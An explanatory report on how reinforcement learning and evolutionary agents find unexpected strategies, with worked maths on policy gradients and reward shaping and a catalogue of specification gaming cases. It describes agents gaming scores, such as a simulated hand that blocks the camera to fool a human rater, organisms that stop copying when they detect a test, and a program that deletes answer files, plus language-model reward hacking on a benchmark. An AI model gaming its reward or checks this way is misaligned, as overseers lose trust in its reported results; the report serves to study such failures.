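# Unexpected strategies learned by reinforcement learning agents from simple reward rules

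## How a scoring rule becomes behaviour

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right action. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher scores. Researchers have applied the method to board games, video games and robots. Mei and Osband (2026) point out in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* that policy gradient methods, one family of reinforcement learning algorithms, now underlie the alignment of large language models.

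Reinforcement learning agents often find ways to raise their score that neither their designers nor expert players foresaw. People admire some of these strategies, such as move 37 in AlphaGo's second game of Go against Lee Sedol in 2016. Others defeat the purpose of the task, as when a boat in a racing game circles for points and never finishes the course. Both kinds result from the same procedure, which is simple enough to follow by hand.

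### The loop

The agent is the program that chooses actions, and the environment is the game, simulation or task that responds to them. Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the field's standard textbook, treats a robot's own motors and sensors as part of the environment because the agent cannot change them at will. It also places the calculation of the score in the environment, because that calculation defines the task.

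Time runs in steps. At each step the agent receives a description of the current situation, called the state, and chooses an action. The environment then produces a new state and a single number, the reward. The rule that generates this number is the reward function. The agent's objective is to maximise the return, which is the total reward over an episode (one game, say, or one trip through a maze), with later reward usually counted for less:

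return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σ γᵗrₜ

Here rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer picks. Changing γ can change which behaviour is best even if the rewards stay the same. A reward of 1 at every step forever has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99. A single immediate reward of 50 is therefore better than that stream when γ is 0.9 but worse when γ is 0.99.

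The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a set of probabilities for each state. Many agents also keep a value function, which estimates the return to expect from each state if the agent follows a given policy. In Sutton and Barto's tic-tac-toe example, the program keeps a table with a value for every position: 1 for positions it has won, 0 for lost or drawn ones, and 0.5 as an initial guess for the rest. It usually plays the move that leads to the highest value, but occasionally plays another at random. After each non-random move, it shifts the earlier position's value a small fraction of the way towards the later one's. If the fraction is a tenth, the first win raises the value of the position just before it from 0.5 to 0.55. The next time the program follows the same path, the value of the position before that one rises from 0.5 to 0.505. Over many games, these updates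 pass credit for winning back towards the opening moves.

Against a shortsighted opponent, this program learns to set traps several moves deep, even though its code contains nothing about traps. It has no model of the opponent and does not search through sequences of future moves. It learns to beat this particular opponent. A player who followed the minimax rule of classical game theory would avoid any position from which it could lose, even if the opponent always blundered there. The learning program will move into such a position if that wins more often, and a spectator who knows sound play might think the move was a mistake.

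If a copy of the learner replaces the fixed opponent, the training becomes self-play. As each side improves, it changes the problem the other side faces. Sutton and Barto ask, as an exercise, whether their program would learn a different policy this way. No human player takes part, so human habits don't directly influence the result.

### What the reward leaves open

The designer of the tic-tac-toe player supplied only a score for the result, so an elegant win scores the same as an ugly one. In the formal theory, one policy is at least as good as another if and only if its expected return is at least as high from every state, and several policies can tie for best.

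Sutton and Barto recommend using the reward to specify what the agent should achieve, not how to achieve it. They warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might find a way to capture them even when doing so loses the game. A designer who cares about the method has to include it in the score. In their example, a robot arm receives +1 for each object it puts in place and a small penalty at each step for jerky motion.

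A plainly stated goal can omit a requirement that seemed too obvious to mention, such as speed. In another of the textbook's exercises, a maze-running robot receives +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, with no discounting, and readers must explain why it shows no improvement. The robot's return is 1 whether it escapes after ten steps or ten thousand. If it instead receives −1 for every step, those two escapes return −10 and −10,000.

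### A worked example of discovery

An agent has to come across the highest-scoring policy before it can adopt it. A small example shows how much this matters.

An agent might have two actions, A with a reward of 1 and B with a reward of 5. It currently picks A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. The agent stores a number for each action, called a preference. A formula called softmax converts preferences into probabilities by making each action's probability proportional to *e* raised to its preference. After each choice, the agent compares the reward with the average of its earlier rewards. If the reward was higher, the agent raises its preference for the chosen action and lowers the other, and if it was lower, the agent does the reverse.

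Suppose the agent has so far tried only A. Its average reward is 1, and each further A gives exactly 1, so the difference from the average is zero and the agent's preferences don't change. This can last a while, since the chance of choosing A a hundred times in a row is about 37%. When the agent happens to choose B, it gets a reward 4 above the average. With a step size of 0.1, Sutton and Barto's update rule then adds about 0.4 to the preference for B and subtracts the same amount from the preference for A, which more than doubles B's probability, from 1% to about 2.2%.

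Averaged over the luck of the draw, and leaving out the step size, the push on B's preference at each step is

π(B) × (r(B) − average reward)

where π(B) is the probability that the agent picks B, r(B) is B's reward, and the average is what the current policy earns. Mei and Osband use the same formula, calling the bracketed difference the action's advantage. At the start the average reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 = 1.04, so the push is 0.01 × 3.96, or about 0.04. Once the agent picks B half the time, the push is 0.5 × (5 − 3) = 1.0.

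| Probability of B | Average reward | Push on B's preference |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1% | 1.04 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 1.40 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 4.60 | 0.36 |
| 99% | 4.96 | 0.04 |

The push is weak at the beginning because B is rare, and weak at the end because B's reward is then close to the average reward. According to the formula, nearly half the time B needs to climb from 1% to 50% is spent getting from 1% to 2%. If B starts at 0.1%, the climb takes about nine times as long. To someone watching the score, the agent seems stuck on A for a long time and then switches to B rather quickly.

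The top row of the table matters most for what follows. If the agent never tries B, it learns nothing about B, and raising B's reward from 5 to 5 million would make no difference. Designers therefore build in exploration, which means trying actions that do not currently look best. They might have the agent act at random a small fraction of the time, as in the tic-tac-toe program, or set its initial estimates far too high, so that every action it tries earns less than expected and it moves on to the others. Exploring often earns the agent less reward, because most actions that look worse are worse. Sutton and Barto write that the trade-off between exploring and using what the agent already knows remains unresolved after decades of mathematical study.

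A third action can make the search much slower. Mei and Osband consider an agent choosing among actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which it initially picks 1%, 5% and 94% of the time. Learning makes both good actions more likely relative to the bad one. But the 0.9 action starts out five times as common as the best action, so the early updates strengthen it more, and for a long time the agent mostly chooses it instead of the best one. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), which introduced this example, found that the algorithm needed more than 7,000 updates to move away from the second-best action. When the 1% and 5% were swapped, it was close to the best policy after 100. The calculation used exact averages rather than random tries, so chance did not cause the delay. Mei and Osband show that a modified learning rule, which gives less weight to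 actions that are both rare and worse than average, moves past the second-best action far sooner from the same start.

The strategy an agent learns depends not only on the reward function but also on the starting policy, the learning rule and the length of training. The agent may never find the behaviour that would score highest, so the one it shows may be only the best it has found so far.

### Whose expectation?

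Anyone who wrote down the payoffs above could have predicted B. In Go or a physics simulation, no one can list the returns of every possible policy in advance, so calling a policy "unexpected" requires more care.

*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) defines surprise as deviation from the expected and distinguishes it from novelty. For example, a chess program might play a move that appears in no record of past games but that any strong player would have predicted. That move is novel but not surprising. Surprise also depends on whose expectations are used. The candidates include the designer, who knows the reward function but perhaps little about the game, and the expert player, who may know nothing about the program.

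Too many researchers in artificial life, who build lifelike systems in software and hardware, were labelling any odd result "emergent". In *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère proposed a test with three conditions. The designer must have specified the system in terms of small local interactions. An observer who knows that design must describe what the running system does in different, larger terms. The link between the two descriptions must also not be obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised. They judged that a robot that follows walls because its program combines wall-seeking with obstacle avoidance failed the test, because anyone who knew the two ingredients could work out the result. Simulated birds that flock under three steering rules had counted as a clear case in 1987. The birds' behaviour had not changed by the time of the paper, but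 Ronald and colleagues thought one could argue that they no longer passed, because the technique had become common in computer graphics and observers knew more about it.

Reinforcement learning fits this scheme well. The designer writes the reward in terms of outcomes, and training produces a large collection of numbers from which it is hard to read off any behaviour. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, add that there are degrees of surprise. They describe an imaginary cleaning robot, produced by simulated evolution, that picks up 72% of the litter on an office floor. Its engineer expected it to work, more or less, but cannot explain how it does so. They call this "unsurprising surprise" and keep "surprising surprise" for cases that completely astonish the observer. Similarly, someone who trains a game-playing agent today expects it to find some unforeseen strategy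 but may have no idea what that strategy will be.

Calling a strategy "unexpected" is a claim about what people expected, so it needs evidence about those people. Ronald and colleagues suggest that researchers who see surprise as a departure from an observer's model should write down their expectations before the experiment. Without such a record, the only evidence is the surprised person's memory, which hindsight can distort. A loophole can seem obvious once somebody has pointed it out, or people may exaggerate their surprise because it makes a better story.

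Expectation also differs from intention. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes about programs that evolve by selection on a score, describes algorithms that subverted their creators' "expectations or intentions". Go experts did not expect Move 37, but it served the designers' intention, which was to win. A designer might also correctly predict that an agent will abuse a sloppy reward, in which case the behaviour is expected but unintended. An unexpected strategy is a high-scoring behaviour that designers or expert players did not foresee, whether or not the designers intended it.

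### Desirable and undesirable solutions

*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), from the AI laboratory DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to put the welcome and unwelcome cases on one scale. It defines specification gaming, which many other writers call reward hacking, as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Its leading example is a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The arm's designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. Lifting the block and placing it is fairly hard, so the arm flipped it over instead, which put the bottom face on top.

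Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum, with the flipped block at the undesirable end and move 37 at the desirable end. A solution's position depends on how correctly the designer specified the task, including the training environment and any auxiliary rewards as well as the main reward. Solutions across the spectrum are equally ingenious, and they attribute the bad ones to errors in the specification rather than flaws in the learning algorithm. On this view, a better algorithm can make matters worse, because it may find an intricate unintended solution that a poorer one would have missed.

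Krakovna and colleagues also concede that they have no objective way to distinguish the two kinds of solution. This matters little in extreme cases, since nobody who wanted a stack of blocks would accept a flipped one, but it matters for the cases in between. Placing a behaviour on the spectrum requires knowing what the designer wanted. The reward function can't settle that, because the question is whether it captures what the designer wanted, even though it is all the agent has to go on. A designer who could write a test that settled every case would have used it as the reward. Krakovna and colleagues observe that people can often recognise a good result that they could not have specified, but this leaves the decision to somebody's judgement.

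Whether an unexpected strategy counts as a failure also depends on the designer's purpose. Krakovna and colleagues argue that for researchers comparing learning algorithms, an agent that exploits a loophole is a good sign, because it has found a novel way to do exactly what they asked. For someone who needs the blocks stacked, it is a failure. Similarly, a programmer who wanted the tic-tac-toe program to beat that one weak opponent would be delighted with its traps, while a teacher who wanted to show a child sound play would think it had cheated. Sometimes the designer has no view in advance. According to Krakovna and colleagues, the assumptions that agents exploit are often details the designer never thought of, so the designer has to decide whether the behaviour is acceptable after seeing it.

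## Reported cases of agents that exploited a score or a simulator

For decades, researchers have traded stories, mostly by word of mouth, about programs that earned high scores in absurd ways. When an agent exploits a mistake, the experimenter usually fixes it and carries on, so few of these episodes are published. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* recorded some of them before people forgot or garbled them, and Krakovna maintains a public list of similar cases. The ten cases below are among the best known.

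*AI Finds A Way* (2026) groups cases by whether the mistake lies in the scoring rule or in the simulated world. Designers generally have to change a rule that rewards something they didn't want, but if the rule is reasonable and the world contains a glitch or an omission, they usually have to fix the world instead. Some of these cases could go in either group, because the rule and the world together define the task.

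### Mistakes in the scoring rule

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a motorboat racing video game. Most people who play it try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress along it. OpenAI's researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but its average score was 20% higher than that of human players, and higher than a boat could get by completing the course normally.

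A boat can circle in the lagoon and hit the same three targets until the episode ends, instead of following the course and leaving each target behind. Which strategy scores more depends on how quickly the targets reappear and how quickly a racing boat reaches new ones. OpenAI had no reason to compare the two strategies before the agent started circling.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote OpenAI's account, proposed several remedies but did not report trying any. The agent could imitate human players, nearly all of whom would head for the finish. People could rate its runs, and Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of such feedback might have prevented the circling. The agent could also train on many similar games and infer that finishing is usually the goal. They warned that an agent trained this way might learn from racing games that driving off the road carries only a small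 penalty, then apply that lesson where the consequences are serious. More simply, removing the reappearing targets or rewarding progress along the course would probably have ended the circling.

Rewarding progress can also go wrong. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal, using reward shaping, which means adding intermediate rewards to make a task easier to learn. According to *Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of Krakovna's list, the agent earned reward for staying upright and for getting closer to the goal, but received no penalty for moving away. It learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

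The agent earned reward during the half of each circle that brought the bicycle closer to the goal, and it received no penalty during the other half. If the goal is far away, a circle with a radius of 30 metres brings the bicycle about 60 metres closer and then takes it 60 metres back, so the agent is rewarded for 60 metres of progress on every lap even though it ends where it started. Riding in circles of a certain size is also very stable. The obvious fix is to penalise moving away from the goal as much as the rule rewards moving toward it. Ignoring discounting, every closed loop then earns a total reward of zero, which is the idea behind a theorem on reward shaping that the next section explains.

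The reward for the flipped Lego block, based on the height of its bottom face, did not fully specify the finished state. Krakovna and colleagues note that the height counted only when the arm was not touching the block. This prevented the agent from earning the reward by holding the block in the air, but not by flipping it, because an upside-down block stays upside down after the arm lets go. They suggest also requiring that the top face be above the bottom face and that the bottom face line up with the top of the blue block. They point out that a designer can easily miss one of these conditions.

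A designer can ask people to judge an agent's results and train a reward model, a program that predicts their judgements, to supply the score. The designer then doesn't have to list every condition for a reward. Clark and Amodei had suggested human feedback for the boat. In a 2017 experiment by Christiano and colleagues, an agent trained this way was supposed to grasp an object with a simulated hand while a human evaluator watched through a camera. It learned to hold the hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp from the evaluator's viewpoint, so it was rewarded without having to grasp the object.

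The agent could have learned to make the hand appear to grasp the object without any idea that someone was watching. Some early movements presumably looked like grasps on camera and got good ratings, so the agent made more of them. *Specification Gaming Examples* describes the hand as pretending to grasp the object in order to trick the evaluator, but nothing in the set-up requires that intention. Krakovna and colleagues say that additional feedback can correct an agent that exploits errors in a reward model, though they don't describe anyone doing so here. A second camera might have worked better than more ratings from the same camera, which still wouldn't have shown whether the hand was holding the object.

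Peter Krcah used an evolutionary algorithm to breed simulated creatures made of blocks that would jump as high as possible. This kind of algorithm tests a population of candidates instead of training a single program. It scores each candidate's trial with a formula called the fitness function, which plays the part of the reward function. It then copies the best candidates with small random changes, discards the rest, and repeats the process over many generations.

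Krcah's first rule scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* reports that this mostly produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, but occasionally produced a tall tower that scored well by standing still. Krcah then scored creatures by how far the block that was lowest at the start rose from the ground. A motionless tower now scored nothing, because that block never left the ground.

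The next experiment produced some extremely tall creatures whose jumps had improved nearly tenfold. Krcah was surprised and looked at what they were doing. Each had a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and as the head came down, the foot swung up into the air. The score was based on the foot, so the creature got an enormous score for falling over. The collection doesn't mention a third rule.

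In 1994, Karl Sims scored simulated block creatures on their average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He had hoped for clever limbs or snakelike movement, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and toppled over, some of them turning somersaults to travel further. Sims kept speed as the score but prevented this by giving each creature time to use up the energy stored in its stance before he began measuring.

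### Mistakes in the simulated world

Sims also bred swimmers, and these exploited the arithmetic of the simulator. It first used a simple Euler method, which advances time in small steps and treats speeds and forces as constant during each step. The errors are tiny for slow movements and grow quickly for fast ones. Textbooks illustrate this with a weight bouncing on a frictionless spring, whose energy should never change. The simplest version of the method multiplies that energy at every step by

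1 + (ωΔt)²

where ω is how fast the weight oscillates (in radians per second) and Δt is the length of the step. If ωΔt is 0.01, the weight gains 0.01% in energy per step, which nobody would notice. If it oscillates thirty times faster, it gains 9% per step and has more than doubled its energy after ten.

Some of Sims's swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly, gained energy from the resulting simulator errors, and shot through the water at unrealistic speeds. Creatures that Sims bred for jumping exploited an error in the collision code, which threw them into the air when they knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way. Sims fixed such errors, and the creatures then evolved many ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

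Nick Cheney and colleagues encountered a related problem when they evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator estimated how long a time step it could use for each robot. It treated robots with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps. The simulator checks for collisions only between steps. A cell moving down at one metre per second travels one millimetre in a step of a thousandth of a second, but five centimetres in a step of a twentieth, which is far enough to end up inside the floor before the next check. The simulator then corrects the error by pushing the cell upwards.

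Some robots evolved to have only a few cells. Their lowest cells repeatedly sank into the floor and were pushed out, which gave the robots free energy to vibrate quickly across the ground. The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum robot size, and changed how it calculated the time step so that cells sank in less.

In 1997 Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm to design software for stopping aircraft on a carrier deck. A landing aircraft hooks onto a cable, and the software slows it by varying the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. A program scored well if it put little mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the search to take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost immediately, even for heavy bombers.

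The result looked suspicious, but the researchers found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so they suspected the simulator. A computer stores a number in a fixed amount of memory, and a number too large for that space can roll over to zero, as an old car's odometer does after 99,999. The winning controllers produced such enormous forces that the calculated force sometimes came out as zero, which the scoring formula counted as a perfectly gentle landing. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* doesn't mention a repair, but the experiment led to early work on deliberately using evolution to find software bugs.

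A score that looks too good can also be genuine. Babak Hodjat was testing a computing platform on a standard problem in which a program has to learn which of several input signals to pass on. The system evolved a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. The team suspected an exploit and tested it on every possible input, but it got them all right. They found that the solution relied on the order in which the platform evaluated rules, so it needed fewer of them.

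The simulated world can include other people's programs. In 1997, students in Risto Miikkulainen's graduate class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinitely large board. One entry was an evolved neural network that computed the coordinates of its moves with an exponential function so that it could reach a wide range of squares (*e*²⁰ is about 485 million). The network evolved to open with a move extremely far away. Its opponents ran out of memory trying to expand their stored boards to include that square, then crashed and forfeited the match. The account includes no fix, and the fault could lie with either the opponents' programs or the tournament rule that counted a crash as a loss.

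A team at the University of Freiburg evolved neural networks to get the highest score in Q*bert, a commercial game that people had played for decades. The player hops around a set of platforms. One agent lured an enemy into jumping off the platforms with it, collected the points for killing the enemy, and repeated this until the trial reached its limit of 100,000 frames. People already knew about the bug that allowed this. Another agent finished the first level in a particular sequence, and the game then failed to move on to the second. The platforms blinked, and the agent wandered about, apparently aimlessly, while it kept gaining points. The best score on record rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million. The game's counter only goes up to 99,999, so it rolled over many times.

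Nobody on the team knew why the bug occurred, and it had not been fixed. The game's original developers, who had made a different version, had not known about it. The agent had set a record for game score, the measure everyone used to compare algorithms on Atari games.

Fixing one exploit doesn't always prevent another. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, and the evolutionary search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected their energy model to forbid this. The next search found another arrangement with very low energy, but it broke a different physical law, and the physicists gave up on the collaboration.

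Charles Ofria wanted to stop simulated self-copying organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. Ofria first had the system test every mutant in a separate environment and delete any that copied faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed flat for a while and then began to climb. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then made the inputs match those of the normal environment. Performing certain tasks raised copying speed, and organisms evolved that performed these tasks only some of the time. One that did so half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test, and afterwards a 50% chance of copying faster in the normal environment. On the third attempt, Ofria succeeded by tracking copying speeds down each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

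### Breeding compared with training

Only the boat, bicycle, Lego block and simulated hand cases come from reinforcement learning. The jumping creatures, swimmers, soft robots, aircraft controllers, tic-tac-toe player and Q*bert player came from evolutionary algorithms, so readers may reasonably question their relevance to this report.

Reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms use the score differently. In the worked example with actions A and B, the agent compared each reward with its average and adjusted its preference for the action it had just taken. An evolutionary algorithm gets one fitness score for a whole trial, with no record of which moments earned it, and relies on random changes to produce something better. It can also redesign the body along with the behaviour, as it did for Sims and Krcah, while most reinforcement learning agents have a fixed body.

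A population of agents can also exploit a score in ways that a single agent can't. GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving candidate programs, once scored the candidates by comparing their output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files. The scoring code gave a perfect mark when the files were missing, so every other candidate got one too.

In both methods, though, the designer can express an intention only through the score and the simulated world. If an evolved creature gains energy by sinking into the floor, that flaw is in the simulator whatever the search method. A reinforcement learning agent may never find it, however, because it explores differently. *Specification Gaming Examples* provides some evidence on this question, since several of its reinforcement learning entries closely match the evolved ones.

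| Flaw | Evolutionary algorithm | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Falling counts as moving | Sims's tall creatures toppled over to gain speed | An agent that could alter its own body grew extremely long legs and fell forward to the goal (2018) |
| Numbers overflow | Feldt's controllers produced forces that the simulator read as zero | A simulated cheetah rewarded for forward speed exploited an overflow error (2021) |
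| Solid objects let things through | Cheney's robots sank into the floor | An agent playing Sonic slipped through the walls of a level (2018) |
| A level fails to end | The Q*bert player collected points on a finished level | An agent in Montezuma's Revenge stayed in the treasure room and collected unlimited points (2019) |

The same list includes the hide-and-seek agents that "surfed" on boxes, which are discussed later with other competing agents. The Q*bert result is part of a series of studies at OpenAI, Uber and Freiburg which showed that evolutionary algorithms could compete with reinforcement learning on Atari games. Because both methods were used to maximize the same scores in the same software, the evolved cases are good evidence of which exploits scores and simulators allow, but weaker evidence of how readily reinforcement learning finds them.

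### What the collections can establish

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a behaviour can happen, and several of these cases are well documented. Videos show Krcah's creatures falling over and the Q*bert agent on its blinking platforms. For most of the cases, somebody also worked out the mechanism, and a repair can test that explanation. After Sims patched the physics, he got creatures that moved realistically, which was decent evidence that the bugs had caused the earlier behaviour. The explanation for the million-point Q*bert game is much less complete, since nobody has said which part of the code went wrong.

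Neither collection shows how often agents behave this way, because neither counts the projects in which nothing odd happened. Krakovna's list had around 60 examples in 2020. If they came from a thousand training projects, 6% of projects produced one, but if they came from a hundred thousand, the figure is 0.06%. Researchers who study language models have begun to publish measured rates, and *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) brings several of them together. In June 2026, for example, the coding company Cursor used an AI auditor to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a software benchmark, and judged that in 63% of the successful attempts the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out. That rate applies to one model on one test. Rogero finds mixed results on whether more capable models exploit their scores more often.

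The way the collections were compiled makes any estimate from them even less reliable. The organisers of *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* asked for stories on digital evolution mailing lists, received over 90, and published 32 as a "greatest hits" collection. Researchers whose experiments went as planned had no story to submit. The contributors became co-authors, so the stories are first-hand, but the people vouching for them are mostly the people who told them. The organisers write that the most common surprise in their field is probably a mismatch between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for. That judgement draws on long experience and may well be right. But 32 stories picked for being surprising are far too little evidence for their further suggestion that evolutionary surprises may be "a universal property of all complex evolving systems".

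The collections also omit exploits that nobody noticed or bothered to report. Feldt's team investigated because the controllers were too good too soon, and Krcah took a closer look after a tenfold jump in the score. An exploit that raised a score by 5% and looked natural on screen might have been published as a modest success. The organisers say that most unexpected results of this kind were never published, because researchers saw them as a distraction. The collections leave out uneventful projects too, and there's no way to tell from the collections which omission is larger.

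Krakovna's list is broader, and its size is hard to interpret. The copy titled *Specification Gaming Examples*, whose newest sources date from 2021, has 62 entries. A later copy, titled *Goal Misgeneralisation*, has 69, with entries up to 2023. It dropped two entries and added nine, six of which concern language models. One addition is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which tried to convince a user that 16 December 2022 was still in the future. The list describes the chatbot's misspecified goal as predicting the next word. This failure differs from the boat's, since nobody has shown that the false date earned the chatbot a higher score. Another addition is an image generator that produced the words "five tigers" instead of tigers.

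According to the labels in the later copy, 26 of the 69 entries come from some form of evolution, 24 from reinforcement learning, and five from agents trained on a reward model. Using the whole list as a count of reinforcement learning failures would therefore include many other cases. The list's growth also reflects publicity, at least in part. According to a comment under *Specification gaming examples in AI*, a forum post about the list, recent attention had brought in a number of new submissions.

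The two collections also overlap. Fourteen of the 62 entries in the earlier copy cite *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* as their source or credit it for the find, so a case that appears in both does not have two independent sources. Other entries have weak sources. The source for a robot vacuum cleaner that learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumper sensors on its back, is a tweet. The later copy omits that entry but keeps one about an image classifier that worked out the labels from where files were stored on a hard drive, for which the only source is a comment on the website Hacker News.

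Hindsight is a problem for these stories too. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* asks readers to allow for it, but argues that experimenters are generally well placed to report their own surprise. That may be true of recent events, but the tic-tac-toe tournament took place in 1997, and the only source Krakovna's list gives for the crash is this same paper, from two decades later. It is easy to believe that the opponents' programs crashed, but much harder to establish after so long how surprised everyone was, or whether one of the students had expected it.

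Replication is mostly missing too. Krakovna's list has columns for authors, sources and videos but none for the number of runs or for attempts by other teams to get the same result. OpenAI reported the average score of its boat but not how many separately trained agents found the lagoon, which would help show whether the circling depended partly on luck in exploration or followed almost inevitably from the score. Krcah's remark that towers appeared "occasionally" is about the closest these cases come to giving a frequency. Unrelated teams working years apart, with different simulators and methods, did all get creatures that scored points by falling over. This looser kind of replication makes it unlikely that the behavior was a quirk of one laboratory's code, but it doesn't show how often it occurs.

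Stories also change as people repeat them, even before journalists cover them. In both copies of Krakovna's list, the 1998 bicycle circles its goal, but Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that it circled its starting point. The explanation fails with this mistake, because a bicycle riding in a perfect circle around its goal stays the same distance from it and would earn nothing for getting closer.

Accounts of the Q*bert agent that jumped off the platforms also differ. According to *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, the game failed to count the jump as a lost life. According to Krakovna's list, killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life to replace the one lost. The first explanation requires a bug, but under the second the agent may have found a worthwhile trade within the rules. The later copy of the list also puts one entry's description under another's heading. The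 heading is about simulated creatures that gained energy by suffocating themselves, but the description is of a different species, from a different program, that lived by eating its young.

Accounts of the boat agent differ on where its reward came from. Krakovna and colleagues use it as an example of badly designed reward shaping, and write that the agent received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the track. In OpenAI's account, the points for hitting targets were the game's own score, and nobody had added them to help the agent learn. The agent behaves the same way in both accounts, but a designer who has added a bad shaping reward can remove it, whereas OpenAI's researchers had adopted an existing score and wrongly assumed that it measured racing.

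## Mathematical accounts of why simple rewards produce unexpected strategies

A score like the one in CoastRunners favours circling when circling earns more points than finishing the race. In an invented example, a race lasts at most 200 steps. A boat that follows the course hits a one-point target every 10 steps and crosses the finish line at step 120 with 12 points. The designer adds a 10-point bonus for finishing, which brings the total to 22, and the race ends there. A lagoon next to the start has three targets that a boat can hit on every 10-step lap, because they reappear in time for the next one. A boat that stays in the lagoon completes 20 laps and collects 60 points.

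Finishing beats circling only if 12 plus the bonus is more than 60, so the bonus must exceed 48. A bonus of 10 is about a fifth of what the designer needs, even though it nearly doubles what a racing boat earns from targets. Discounting raises the required bonus because the bonus arrives late. If γ is 0.99, a reward at step 120 counts for 30% of its face value, and the bonus has to be about 60.

Even a bonus of 49 doesn't make racing directly to the finish the best strategy. The course takes 120 steps, so the boat has 80 to spare. It can circle for eight laps, collect 24 points and then race to the finish, which earns 24 points more than the direct race, however large the bonus. To make the direct race best, the designer has to change something else, for example by subtracting half a point for every step.

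| Strategy | Bonus of 10 | Bonus of 49 | Bonus of 10, minus 0.5 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race straight to the finish | 22 | 61 | −38 |
| Circle for all 200 steps | 60 | 60 | −40 |
| Circle for 80 steps, then race | 46 | 85 | −54 |

The designer probably compared racing well with racing badly, and any of these rules ranks those two correctly. But the reward function ranks every strategy available to the boat, including ones the designer never considered.

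Designers of language model agents still make this kind of calculation. The search agents in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) look up documents before answering a question. They earn up to 1 for the answer and up to 0.25 for retrieving useful documents, so a fully correct answer always scores higher than a completely wrong one. The equivalent in the boat race would be to cap the points from targets below the bonus for finishing. But a better answer can still score lower than a worse one when the two are closer in quality. For example, an answer worth 0.4 with no useful documents scores 0.40, while an answer worth 0.2 with perfect retrieval scores 0.45.

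### Shaping that doesn't pay for going in circles

The bicycle that circled its starting point did so because of an intermediate reward that was supposed to help it learn. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of reward shaping that cannot cause this problem. The designer first chooses a potential function Φ, which assigns a number to every state, such as a measure of how close it is to the goal. Whenever the agent moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives an extra reward of

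F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Their theorem is that this extra reward leaves the optimal policies unchanged, whatever function the designer picks for Φ.

The proof depends on a sum in which nearly everything cancels. Over the first three steps, the agent's extra reward, discounted in the usual way, is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)]

The first bracket contains +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The terms in Φ(s₂) cancel in the same way, which leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After n steps the total is

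γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

so the route between the first state and the last makes no difference. If the task goes on forever and γ is below 1, the first term shrinks to nothing, and shaping changes the return of every policy by −Φ(s₀). For tasks that end, the designer can get the same result by setting Φ to zero in the final states. The agent doesn't choose where it starts, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the ranking of policies stays as it was.

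For the bicycle, the potential Φ could be minus the distance to the goal. If the discount factor γ is 1, the shaping rewards around a closed loop sum to zero, because the loop starts and ends in the same state and Φ(s₀) − Φ(s₀) = 0. If γ is below 1, the sum for a single loop can be slightly above or below zero, but the shaping rewards over the rest of the trajectory offset the difference.

The targets in the lagoon fail this test. After one lap the boat is back where it started, with the same targets in front of it and three more points, and no choice of Φ can produce that gain.

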